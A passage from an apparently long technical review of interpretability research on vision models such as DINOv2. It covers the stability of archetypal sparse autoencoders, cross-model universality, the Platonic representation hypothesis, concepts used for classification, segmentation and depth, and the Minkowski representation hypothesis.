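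The full version is impractical, since ImageNet produces about 250 million DINOv2 tokens and W would need a weight for every combination of atom and token. Fel and colleagues instead use k-means clustering to summarise the tokens as 32,000 centroids, each the average of one cluster. They then keep the centroids C fixed and train only the weights. Because centroids are averages, they miss the most extreme activations, and atoms built from them cannot reach those activations either. The relaxed version therefore adds a small correction to each atom:

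D = WC + Λ, with every row of Λ no longer than a limit δ.

This version nearly matches TopK's R² in the table, with a stability of 0.93 instead of 0.54.

### Whether stable concepts are the model's own

High stability does not by itself show that the concepts belong to the model, because runs that could not have differed would also be stable. For example, a program that did not use DINOv2 and always returned the same 2,000 arbitrary directions would have a stability of 1.

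Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the archetypal runs had little opportunity to diverge. The published code computes the centroids once, shares them between runs and starts each atom at a centroid, so two runs have identical dictionaries before training begins. To separate the effect of this shared start from the effect of the constraint, they trained SAEs on DINOv2 patch tokens from photographs of rabbits. The stability scores below are one minus the distance they report.

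| SAE | Stability | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random starts | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.93 | 0.57 |

An ordinary SAE that started from the shared centroids was more stable than the archetypal one, so the constraint did not cause the stability. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, this time on a small language model. After 50 million training tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. The constraint slowed convergence in this experiment.

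A second problem is that DINOv2's activations are not centred on zero, so vectors that stay close to the data all point partly in the same direction, which raises the cosine between them. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.30 between different centroids, which dropped to zero once they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the activations, which would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. The original results are consistent with an offset. The stable ranks that Fel and colleagues list imply that a single direction accounts for 17% of the total squared length of the relaxed archetypal atoms, compared with 0.7% for the TopK atoms.

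The rebuttal's vision experiments cover only one image class and one set of training settings, and its experiment with different starts used only a language model. The rebuttal still undermines stability as evidence for archetypal concepts, including those in the 32,000-atom DINOv2 dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which uses the same constraint. The dictionary's atoms may well be meaningful, but showing this would require other evidence.

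Fel and colleagues also offer evidence from two tests where the right answer is known. In the first, they made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs on a vision model's activations, with one atom per object. They then measured how accurately the best atom for each object indicated whether that object was in the picture. On DINOv2, TopK scored 81% and the archetypal SAE 95%. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set. In the second test, they compared atoms with the directions that a classifier's final layer uses for its classes. With 32,000 atoms on a supervised vision transformer, the average best cosine was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The advantage depended on the settings, and with 512 atoms on another network, the loosest version did worse than TopK.

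These tests are better evidence than stability because they compare atoms with something outside the SAE. They don't show whether the constraint or the k-means initialisation is responsible for the results. Training an ordinary SAE from the same initialisation could settle this.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tries to improve agreement without giving runs a shared starting point. It fixes the dot product between each atom and its encoder row at one, and reports better agreement across seeds in language models. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim and Dasari, 2026) predicts from a single run which atoms will recur. Atoms in crowded parts of the dictionary are the most likely to recur, perhaps partly because a crowded region has more chances for a close match.

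### One code for several models

Comparing dictionaries across models is harder, because a direction in DINOv2's activation space has no counterpart in SigLIP's. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* by training one code for several models. Each model has its own encoder and dictionary, but each position in the code must represent the same concept in all of them.

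One universal sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned 6,144 concepts from the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet labels. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes its activations for a batch of images, and uses the resulting code to reconstruct the activations of all three models. It then uses the sum of the three errors to update the chosen model's encoder and dictionary. Training favours shared concepts because a concept that helps reconstruct all three models' activations reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single model's.

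A code computed from one model's activations explained between 25% and 45% of the variance (R²) in another's. This is the most direct evidence of overlap, since R² would be zero or below if the code contained nothing useful about the second model. When the code was used to reconstruct activations from the same model, R² was 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT. Separate SAEs reached about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so sharing a code made reconstruction less accurate.

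To count shared concepts, Thasarathan and colleagues used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each concept's activity was spread over the three models. A concept scores 1 if it is active equally often in all three, 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts scored 1. Another group scored around 0.6, which suggests that mainly two models share these concepts. Few scored below 0.2.

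Being active equally often is a weak form of sharing, because a concept could be active on different images in each model. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often the 1,000 concepts that contributed most to reconstructions were active in all three models on the same patch. When a concept was active in DINOv2, it was active in all three models 27% of the time on average, compared with 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the ViT. For the top 100 concepts, it was between 50% and 80%. They conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Part of that correlation may arise because concepts that are active more often tend to score higher on both importance and co-activation.

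The few concepts found only in DINOv2 mostly concern geometry. Some respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, and others to scenes viewed at an angle, slopes in the background, or the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues link these concepts to DINOv2's training, which rewards similar outputs for different crops of a scene. The explanation is plausible and fits DINOv2's advantage over caption-trained models at estimating depth, but they did not test it by changing the training.

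They also compared the universal dictionaries with those of SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 26% of DINOv2's atoms, 23% of SigLIP's and 38% of the ViT's had a match with a cosine above 0.5. They suggest that universal training uncovers concepts that separate training misses. Instability could also explain the low overlap, since two ordinary TopK runs on the same model also produce many atoms that don't match.

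### Dimensions that recur in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared far more models by not working in activation space at all. They gave 162 networks the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded how similar each network's activations were for every pair of photographs. They then approximated each table of similarities S as

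S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has no negative entries. Each of its 50 columns is a "dimension" that assigns a weight to every photograph. One column might have high weights for animals and another for red things. Because the photographs are the same for every network, the columns are directly comparable.

A dimension's universality score is its average squared cosine with its matched dimension in each of the other 161 networks, corrected for chance. The method does not reward agreement between models, so this is a more independent test than a shared code. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on one network typically agreed only to 0.84, so if that is taken as the practical maximum, the best dimensions reached about 64% of it.

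People judged what the top photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions had in common. At the low end of the universality scale, they found no clear pattern in 78% of dimensions. At the high end this fell to 4%, and 80% showed a shared kind of object or meaning, sometimes with a shared appearance. The photographs mostly show single objects, which favours dimensions about object categories, but the ranking of models was similar on a set of cluttered scenes.

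Universal dimensions were no more important than others for rebuilding a network's own similarities (correlation 0.01), so a list of shared concepts leaves out much of what any one model represents. The universal SAE's result was different, though the two studies define importance differently.

Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (r = 0.74) and people's judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out (r = 0.76). Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted its universality. Architecture and the amount of training data had no significant effect either, but some of these comparisons involved only about ten models and could easily have missed an effect.

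### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further, proposing that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

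The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, a vision model finds the 10 most similar images and a language model finds the 10 most similar captions. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, and it was higher for stronger language models. Measures that compare all the similarities at once also rose.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Greater width inflates measures of overall similarity, and greater depth gives more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions to measure how high the scores would be by chance. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a common measure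 of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on a common overall geometry.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison mixes two distinctions, local against global and neighbours against distances. They added a global measure that ignores distances. It links all the images into one network with the shortest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree) and counts the links that two models share. This measure also rose with model size after correction. When they reduced the weight of a shared link by about 60% for a 10% mismatch in its length, both the local and the global scores fell to less than 40% of their original values. The distinction between neighbours and distances is therefore well supported.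 The evidence for the global claim is weaker, because at least half of the tree's links join an image to its nearest neighbour.

Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse between an image model and a text model. In a set of 1,024 images, the closest match to a car may be another vehicle. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets. On ImageNet photographs, the rank correlation between DINOv2's and DINOv3's pairwise distances was about 0.82, and image–text pairs reached only 51–58% of the level for vision models.

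There is good evidence that vision models share a large amount of structure, including fine detail, but weaker evidence that they become more alike as they improve. Mahner and colleagues found no such trend across their 162 models, although their score averages over many weak networks and could miss convergence among the strongest.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that the evidence for shared structure fits a modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. It does not show that the models are recovering reality itself. Similar training images could be one reason for the shared structure. The supervised ViT in the universal SAE learned from ImageNet, which also helped guide the selection of DINOv2's training images. In a small comparison, Mahner and colleagues tested four models that differed only in their training images. The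 model trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, about half that of the models trained on varied objects.

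## Which concepts classification, segmentation and depth estimation use

A concept can recur across training runs and models without mattering to any task. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues looked for the concepts in DINOv2 that linear probes use to name objects, segment scenes and estimate depth. They used the 32,000-atom archetypal dictionary introduced earlier, for the Base model with four registers. On average, eight atoms are active per token, and R² is above 0.88. The atoms draw on 128,000 centroids, which summarise activations from 1.4 million ImageNet images. Because the stability of such dictionaries is in doubt, another one might divide the same activations into somewhat different concepts.

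The classification probe was trained on ImageNet, the segmentation probe on ADE20k, and the depth probe on NYU, a collection of indoor scenes with measured distances.

### Scoring a concept's importance

Let w be the weights that a linear probe uses for one output. Replacing the activation a with the SAE's reconstruction gives, apart from constants,

w · a ≈ z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + z_m(w · d_m),

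where z₁ to z_m are the coefficients and d₁ to d_m the atoms. The output is now a sum with one term per concept. The factor w · dᵢ is the concept's alignment with the output, or how much the output rises for each unit of the concept. Averaging over many tokens gives the score that Fel and colleagues use:

importance of concept i = (mean of zᵢ) × (w · dᵢ).

Suppose one concept has a mean coefficient of 0.5 and an alignment of 2, and another has a mean coefficient of 0.1 and an alignment of 6. Their scores are 1.0 and 0.6. The first contributes more on average, although a unit of the second raises the output three times as much. Coefficients are never negative, so a negative score means the concept lowers the output.

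The score can understate the importance of rare concepts. The second concept's mean of 0.1 could come from a coefficient of 10 on one token in a hundred, and on that token the concept would add 60 to the output. It might determine the output wherever it occurs and still rank below a weak concept that is always active.

For a linear readout, setting a concept's coefficient to zero lowers the output by exactly that concept's term, whichever other concepts are active. Several standard importance measures, some based on gradients and others on hiding parts of the input, therefore give this same term as the concept's score. Fel and colleagues proved in their 2023 comparison of concept methods that this score is optimal under common tests that delete or insert concepts in order of importance.

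The proof does not extend to nonlinear readouts, where the effect of one concept can depend on another. Suppose the output is the larger of two concepts' coefficients, and both equal 1. Removing either concept alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1. Adding a fixed score for each concept cannot predict both results.

Even with linear probes, the score measures a concept's effect on the probe's outputs, not on its decisions. A classifier chooses the class with the highest output, so a concept that adds 1 to every class's output would seem important for every class without changing any prediction. The depth probe gives scores to 256 ranges of distance and then normalises them to calculate a depth, so the proof covers the scores but not strictly the depth. A probe may also use information in the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, which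 is up to 12% of the variance.

### Different tasks, different concepts

Classification used the largest share of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth estimation, and the three sets of concepts often overlapped very little. Fel and colleagues suggest that classification used more concepts because its probe has to separate more categories. If so, the larger share reflects the task more than it reflects DINOv2. The top concepts for each task also point in more similar directions than random concepts do, but choosing concepts that align with the same probe would make that likely anyway.

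Fel and colleagues then examined the highest-scoring concepts to work out what they represent. They tested the most unusual classification concepts by masking parts of images, and sorted the depth concepts by editing images in five ways. They interpreted the segmentation concepts by looking at where the concepts are active. For concepts that appear only on registers, they counted activations by token position but interpreted the concepts by inspection.

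### Concepts that are active everywhere except on the object

For many ImageNet classes, one of the three most important concepts is active across most of the image but not on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit, it covers the surroundings up to the rabbit's outline. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts and illustrate them with rabbits, foxes and cats. In their blog post, they describe a typical pair of leading concepts for a class, one active on the object and the other around it.

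A simple background detector could produce the same map. To rule this out, Fel and colleagues used RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how strongly the concept activates. They ran the model 8,000 times for each explanation. Each location's score is the concept's average activation over the runs in which that location was visible.

For example, suppose the masks hide the rabbit in half the trials and, independently, the grass in half. If the concept's activation is 1 when the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise, the rabbit scores 1 and the grass scores 0.5. In the actual tests, the animal was the most important region even though the concept was active elsewhere, and hiding the animal made the concept disappear. Attention can carry information about the animal to the tokens around it.

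The masking results are good evidence that Elsewhere concepts depend on the object. Fel and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model has learned a form of negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but this token is not part of it. The masking results are weaker evidence for that. A figure caption in the conference version of the paper mentions another interpretation, that the background tokens contain some of the evidence for the object. The outlier tokens described earlier show that this can happen.

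Under the second interpretation, we still need to explain why the concept is absent from the object itself. The way the dictionary is built may be the reason. Its atoms are close to weighted averages of real activations, and background tokens from rabbit photographs may form their own cluster. An atom near that cluster would respond to the surroundings of rabbits, while tokens on the rabbit would activate other atoms. This would look like negation even if the model did not compute negation.

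The classifier also cannot use the "not here" information in an Elsewhere concept, because it receives the class token and the average of the patch tokens, and averaging discards the locations at which a concept was active. Suppose a rabbit covers 64 of 256 patches. A concept with an activation of 1 on the rabbit averages 0.25 over the image, and an Elsewhere concept with an activation of 1 on the other 192 patches averages 0.75. If both have the same alignment with "rabbit", the classifier treats both as evidence for a rabbit, and the Elsewhere concept scores three times as high because it covers three times the area.

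Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence in this way makes recognition more robust when something hides part of the object. In the example, covering half the rabbit would halve the first average, while the Elsewhere concept could stay active as long as enough of the rabbit remained visible. This is plausible, but the masking experiments measured concept activation, not classifier accuracy.

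Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed whole groups of atoms to see which ones probes need. They took two crops of each image, shifted by one patch, and measured how much each atom's activation map changed where the crops overlapped. Atoms with stable maps formed a local group, and those with unstable maps formed a context-dependent group. They then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained new probes. The results for DINOv2 Base were:

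| Atoms removed | ADE20k segmentation (% overlap) | NYU depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 0.750 |
| Context-dependent | 26.1 | 0.754 |
| Local | 15.5 | 0.840 |

Removing the context-dependent group also improved ImageNet accuracy for all three sizes of DINOv2 tested. Classification therefore does not seem to need these atoms, although a retrained probe can find the same information in what remains. The experiment does not show whether Elsewhere concepts are necessary, because one that covers the background steadily would barely change between the two crops and so could belong to the local group.

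### Why heatmaps of these concepts mislead

In a heatmap, an Elsewhere concept for rabbits can look like a grass detector, so a reader might conclude that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them and expect it to fail on a rabbit indoors. Editing the image can show which kind of concept it is. Replacing the grass should switch off a grass detector but not an Elsewhere concept, while removing the rabbit should switch off the Elsewhere concept but not a grass detector.

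A masking map highlights the rabbit for an Elsewhere concept as well as for an ordinary rabbit concept, so telling the two concepts apart requires both maps.

In other models, too, the patch where an atom is most active may not be the one that causes the activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the activations of SAE atoms in CLIP back to the image patches that produced them. One atom, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. The patches responsible showed spilled pills, and the atom responded only when the picture also contained a frowning face. The researchers checked the first 100 atoms at each layer by hand and found few such mismatches in early layers but about 14 at layer 22.

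They confirmed the tracing with an insertion test. Starting from a blank image, they added patches in order of importance and measured how quickly the atom's activation returned. It returned faster when they ranked patches by traced importance than by where the atom was active. In a follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) describe a CLIP atom for "three". Its most active patches look arbitrary, but tracing leads to three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.

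These atoms differ from Elsewhere concepts, which systematically activate outside the object. For both, the location of an activation can be a poor guide to its cause, especially in later layers. The 14% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from a manual check of one model.

### Boundary concepts

The 50 most important concepts for segmentation were all active along the edges of objects. Some followed the limbs of animals, and others followed rooflines or the spines of sea urchins. Edge concepts make sense for this task, because a segmentation probe has to locate the boundaries between regions.

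The abstract of the conference version states that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors. A list of 50 concepts out of 32,000 can't show that, and the version revised in May 2026 omits the word. The importance scores also don't measure how much worse segmentation would be without these concepts. Deleting them and measuring the change would test this more directly.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far inspection can be trusted. They trained SAEs on DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 and tested how well different kinds of evidence explain an atom. They gave a language model the evidence and two new images, and asked which image would activate the atom more. The images had similar embeddings but very different activations for that atom. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy for DINOv3 in per cent.

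| Evidence about the atom | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images with high activation | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| Both, plus reconstructed images with the atom made stronger or weaker | 74.8 | 76.2 |

When given only the most activating images, the ones people usually inspect, the language model was wrong about a third of the time on birds. Adding examples of low activation helped on both collections, while adding the reconstructions helped only on birds. Part of the problem is that two atoms can be active on the same patches for different reasons. Gu and colleagues show a pair in which one atom tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is.

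Boundary concepts are ambiguous in the same way. A concept active along a rabbit's outline might respond to the outline itself, the contrast between fur and grass, or the presence of two objects in one patch. We can be fairly confident that these concepts are active at boundaries, but less confident about what they detect there.

### Three families of depth cue

A single photograph contains several clues to distance, called monocular cues because they need only one eye. To find out which ones DINOv2 uses, Fel and colleagues took the 100 most important concepts for depth estimation and edited images in five ways. They suppressed shadows with a local median filter, removed fine detail with a general blur, and emphasised geometric patterns with a high-pass filter, which keeps only rapid changes in brightness. They also strengthened soft edges to preserve contours, and warped images to distort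 their perspective.

They recorded how each edit changed each concept's activation and placed concepts with similar responses near each other on a two-dimensional map. Three clusters appeared:

| Family | What the concepts seem to detect | Edits that affected them most |
|---|---|---|
| Projective geometry | lines that converge towards a vanishing point | warping, high-pass filter |
| Shadows | soft changes in lighting, cast shadows | median filter |
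| Local frequency transitions | changes between fine detail and smooth or blurred areas | blur, median filter |

The evidence for these categories is stronger than for the boundary concepts because it comes from measured responses to changes in the image. But the edits do not isolate individual cues. A median filter removes fine texture as well as shadows, and it affected two of the three families. Fel and colleagues also report that many concepts respond to a mixture of cues, so the families may be the clearest cases on a continuum. The mapping method, UMAP, preserves which points are close together but not overall distances, so the gaps between clusters on the map are not strong evidence that the families are separate.

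The geometric family has some independent support, since several of the concepts that the universal SAE of Thasarathan and colleagues found only in DINOv2 also responded to converging lines. A cleaner test for shadows would be to render the same scene with and without a cast shadow and measure how the concept's activation and the predicted depth change. The five edits show what changes the concepts, but not how much each family contributes to accurate depth estimates.

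### Concepts found only on registers

To find concepts specific to one kind of token, Fel and colleagues calculated each concept's average activation at each of the 261 token positions over 1.4 million images. They called this the concept's footprint and used entropy to measure how widely it spreads. If p_t is the share of the concept's total activation at position t, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t.

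A concept that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0. One spread evenly over the four registers has an entropy of 1.39, and one spread evenly over all 261 tokens has an entropy of 5.56. Most concepts had high entropy. A concept can have high entropy without covering the whole image at once. For example, a concept for rabbit ears would have high entropy if ears appeared in different places in different photographs.

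Some of the low-entropy concepts were active only in one part of the image, such as the left side or the bottom. Hundreds of others were active only on registers, and one was active only on the class token. That one was active for every image, so it carries no information about the image's content. Fel and colleagues compare it to a passport that identifies the token as the class token.

The register-only concepts seem to describe the photograph as a whole. Fel and colleagues found concepts for lighting, motion blur, artistic style, wide-angle distortion and the patterns of light that water casts. This fits the original purpose of registers, which was to store information about the whole image.

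There are only four times as many registers as class tokens, so the number of tokens cannot explain why hundreds of concepts appear only in registers and just one appears only in the class token. The class token may still contain a lot of information, because the count excludes shared concepts and the class token can share any number of them with patches and registers. Registers may likewise contain information about objects through concepts they share with patches.

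The labels depend on interpretation, although the count does not. A set of photographs with motion blur may also have sport, low light or a type of camera in common. Blurring a sharp photograph and checking whether the "motion blur" concept becomes active would test whether the concept responds to blur or to one of these other features.

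## Concepts as convex regions: the Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel and colleagues searched for task-relevant concepts in DINOv2 by treating each concept as a direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis. They also measured how the 32,000 directions in their dictionary lie relative to one another, and how the tokens of a single image lie in activation space. Several results fit poorly with the idea that each activation is a sparse sum of nearly independent directions, so they proposed that a concept is a bounded region of activation space, with extreme examples at its corners.

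### Comparing the dictionary with evenly spread directions

The comparison used two artificial dictionaries of the same size. One contained random directions, and the other approximated a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement of vectors with the lowest possible coherence (the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors). The approximation took six hours to compute on one GPU and had a coherence of 0.066. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine among half a billion pairs is roughly 0.2, though a typical one is about 0.04.

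Most pairs of learned atoms were also nearly orthogonal, but more pairs had large positive or negative cosines than in either artificial dictionary. Only a minority of pairs therefore depart from the linear picture. In an interview with Lang (2026), in *A Beautiful Puzzle*, Fel still described vision model features as nearly orthogonal and similar to a Grassmannian frame.

The SAE may cause some of the excess. Its atoms are close to weighted averages of activations, which point partly in the same direction unless the mean activation is subtracted first, as Brzozowski and Chung found. Fel and colleagues describe the dictionary as starting from random directions and becoming more coherent during training, but the public code for this kind of SAE starts from cluster centres, which may already be coherent. A dictionary of randomly chosen activations would be a more informative baseline than random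 directions.

Some atoms point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, vertical and horizontal lines, and people on the left and right of the picture. One such pair is enough to bring the coherence close to 1. These pairs may be partly an artefact of the SAE, whose coefficients cannot be negative. Suppose shirts vary along one axis, from black at (−1, 0) to white at (1, 0). A method that allowed negative coefficients could represent this axis with one atom, but the SAE needs two. Merging each opposite pair into one signed atom would remove this conflict with near-orthogonality.

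The opposite meanings probably come from DINOv2. The pairs are also evidence against a large shared offset in this dictionary, since two averages of activations can point in opposite directions only if the activations surround the origin. The pairs matter when searching the dictionary by cosine similarity, because a cosine near −1 can mean that two atoms represent opposite ends of the same property.

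The atoms are also concentrated in some parts of the space. A dictionary's singular values measure how far its atoms collectively extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If 32,000 atoms of length one were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, every singular value would be about 6.5, but the learned dictionary's singular values fall steeply. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is because DINOv2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE reduces its squared error most by placing atoms where the variation is large. Such uneven variation would not rule out the linear hypothesis, since independent concepts of unequal strength also produce it.

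If a network placed concepts that occur together near each other, atoms for rabbits and grass might have similar directions. Fel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between how strongly two atoms are active together and how similar their directions are, which accounts for 8% of the variance. Even this weak relation may come from the method. The sum of each pair's co-activation times its dot product, including each atom paired with itself, equals the total squared length of the SAE's reconstructions, which is always positive. As they point out, any method that rebuilds activations as sums of atoms may therefore tend towards a positive correlation. Sparsity probably has the opposite effect. Only about eight atoms can be active per token, so activating two near-copies wastes a place, and similar atoms tend to replace each other.

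The atoms' Hoyer scores are consistent with the linear picture, in which concepts are spread over many neurons. The score is 1 for a vector that uses a single neuron and averages about 0.20 for random vectors. The atoms scored slightly above the random average and far below 1.

### How the tokens of one image are arranged

These doubts about the SAE don't apply to evidence taken directly from the tokens. Using activations from a million images, Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify a token's position in the image. Accuracy was almost perfect up to layer 8, then fell sharply for patches.

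The classifier has one weight vector for each of the 256 patch positions. In early layers, these vectors spread over many dimensions, so each position has nearly its own direction. In the last layers, they form a smooth sheet near a plane, so two coordinates describe a position. Averaging the activations at each position, without a classifier, gave consistent results. The SAE also found three atoms, for the left, right and bottom of the image, that were weakly active across the entire dataset. Atoms that are always active conflict with strict sparsity, but these are only three of 32,000.

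A linear readout alone would be weak evidence about how a model organises position. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes probes that predict 12 object positions from DINOv3's class token with an average R² of 0.88. Probes on an untrained network of the same design reached 0.66 with a tuned penalty on large weights. Much of what a probe recovers can therefore come from the images and the architecture. The collapse to a plane is more informative because it happens between layers of the trained model.

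DINOv2 also encodes other geometric information in few dimensions. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) reports that a readout from eight dimensions was nearly as good as the full linear probe in every layer up to the eleventh. Models trained to reconstruct masked images lacked this property at most depths.

Fel and colleagues also ran principal component analysis on the patch tokens of each image separately. They coloured each patch by its coordinates along the three directions of greatest variation, using one direction each for red, green and blue. The colours change smoothly across the image, often with transitions at the edges of objects. A few directions account for most of the variation. When they analysed five photographs of snow leopards together, the leopards occupied matching parts of the space, so the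 arrangement is not specific to one image.

Position does not seem to be the main cause of this smoothness. On average, position matched the third and fifth components rather than the strongest ones. The map also stayed smooth when Fel and colleagues removed the position directions from the tokens of a rabbit photograph.

The smoothness could also come from the photographs. Neighbouring patches usually show the same surface, so they still resemble each other after the position code is removed. Even a map of each patch's average colour would be smooth across a rabbit's fur. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the smoothness comes from training.

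Fel and colleagues interpret the smooth maps as interpolation, in which tokens shift gradually between a small number of landmarks. They suggest this may arise because DINOv2 learns to match prototype proportions during training. But those proportions describe the output of the head, which is a nonlinear network, so a token can receive proportions of 0.7 and 0.3 for two prototypes without being a weighted average of two points in its own space.

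### Conceptual spaces

The idea that concepts are regions comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. In his theory of conceptual spaces, an object is a point whose coordinates are qualities such as hue, weight and temperature. The qualities belong to domains, such as colour. A concept occupies a convex region, which means that every point on the straight line between two members is also a member. If two shades count as red, for example, so do all the shades between them.

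Concepts based on prototypes are automatically convex if every object belongs to the category of its nearest prototype. The points closer to the rabbit prototype than to the fox prototype form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The rabbit category is the overlap of one such half-space for each rival category, and an overlap of half-spaces is always convex.

Fel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a way to apply this theory to vision models. The region that each group of archetypes spans corresponds to a convex concept, and the archetypes serve as prototypes. The match is loose, because under the nearest-prototype rule a prototype, such as a typical rabbit, lies inside its category, while an archetype is a corner of the region and so an extreme case. The new hypothesis differs from the linear one because its concept regions are bounded and have corners, not because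 they are convex. The activations that a linear probe scores positively form a half-space, which is also convex.

In related work on language models, Kiho Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that categories form polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as triangles and pyramids. But Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with completely random concepts and found the same geometry. Finding a polytope is therefore not enough to show that a network organises its categories this way.

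### The hypothesis and a small example

The Minkowski representation hypothesis starts from a set of archetypes a₁ to a_c, with many more archetypes than dimensions, and divides them into m groups called tiles, T₁ to T_m. For each tile Tᵢ, the region Pᵢ contains every weighted average of its archetypes, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. The set of activations X must then meet two conditions:

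- Minkowski sum: X = P₁ ⊕ … ⊕ P_m, which is the set of all points obtained by taking one point from each region and adding them.
- Block-convex coding: every activation x is a sum over a small set S of active tiles,

x = Σ_{i in S} Σ_{j in Tᵢ} zⱼaⱼ,

where the weights zⱼ are non-negative and sum to one within each active tile.

The conference version by Fel and colleagues has a third condition, that archetypes from the same tile should appear as blocks in the table of co-activations. The revised version leaves this condition out of the definition but still uses blocks as evidence.

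A token in a two-dimensional activation space could combine one tile for animals and one for position:

| Tile | Archetype | Location | Weight in this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | rabbit | (4, 1) | 0.75 |
| Animal | fox | (1, 4) | 0 |
| Animal | cat | (1, 1) | 0.25 |
| Position | left | (−1, 0) | 0.25 |
| Position | right | (1, 0) | 0.75 |

The animal part is 0.75 × (4, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 1) = (3.25, 1), and the position part is (0.5, 0). The token is their sum, (3.75, 1), which represents something mostly rabbit-like towards the right of the image. The animal archetypes span a triangle. Sliding this triangle along the whole position segment covers every possible token, giving a four-sided region with corners at (0, 1), (5, 1), (2, 4) and (0, 4).

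In a sparse sum of directions, a larger rabbit coefficient always means more rabbit, and the cat coefficient can stay the same. Here the rabbit weight cannot exceed 1, and raising it lowers the weight on the fox or the cat. SpaDE, the distance-based SAE described earlier, has the same restriction, but all its atoms belong to a single tile.

The hypothesis includes a version of its rival, because any sparse sum of directions with bounded, non-negative coefficients fits the block-convex code. For example, a concept with direction d and a coefficient between 0 and 3 is a tile with two archetypes, the zero vector and 3d. Evidence favours the new hypothesis only if it shows something more specific, such as tiles in which several archetypes compete.

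The two conditions are also hard to satisfy together, because the first includes sums that use every tile, while the second allows only a few tiles per activation. Fel and colleagues indicate a looser reading, in which different inputs select different tiles and the activations form a union of many smaller sums. The choice of reading affects the tests, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex but a union of such sums need not be. Fel and colleagues also prove that activations alone generally do not determine a unique set of regions.

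### The argument from attention

Fel and colleagues argue that attention produces this geometry by construction. For each token in the image, an attention head computes a value vector vⱼ, the vector that the head will average. It then uses a softmax to compute weights αⱼ, which are positive and sum to one, and outputs

y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₂₆₁v₂₆₁.

This is a weighted average, so y lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. Next, a linear map W converts the output to the full 768 dimensions. Applying W to the average gives the same result as applying it to each value vector and then averaging, so W moves the corners of the region but leaves the weights unchanged. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads. This total is a sum of one point from each head's region, so it lies in the Minkowski sum of those regions. In the example, one head could supply the animal part (3.25, 1) and another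 the position part (0.5, 0).

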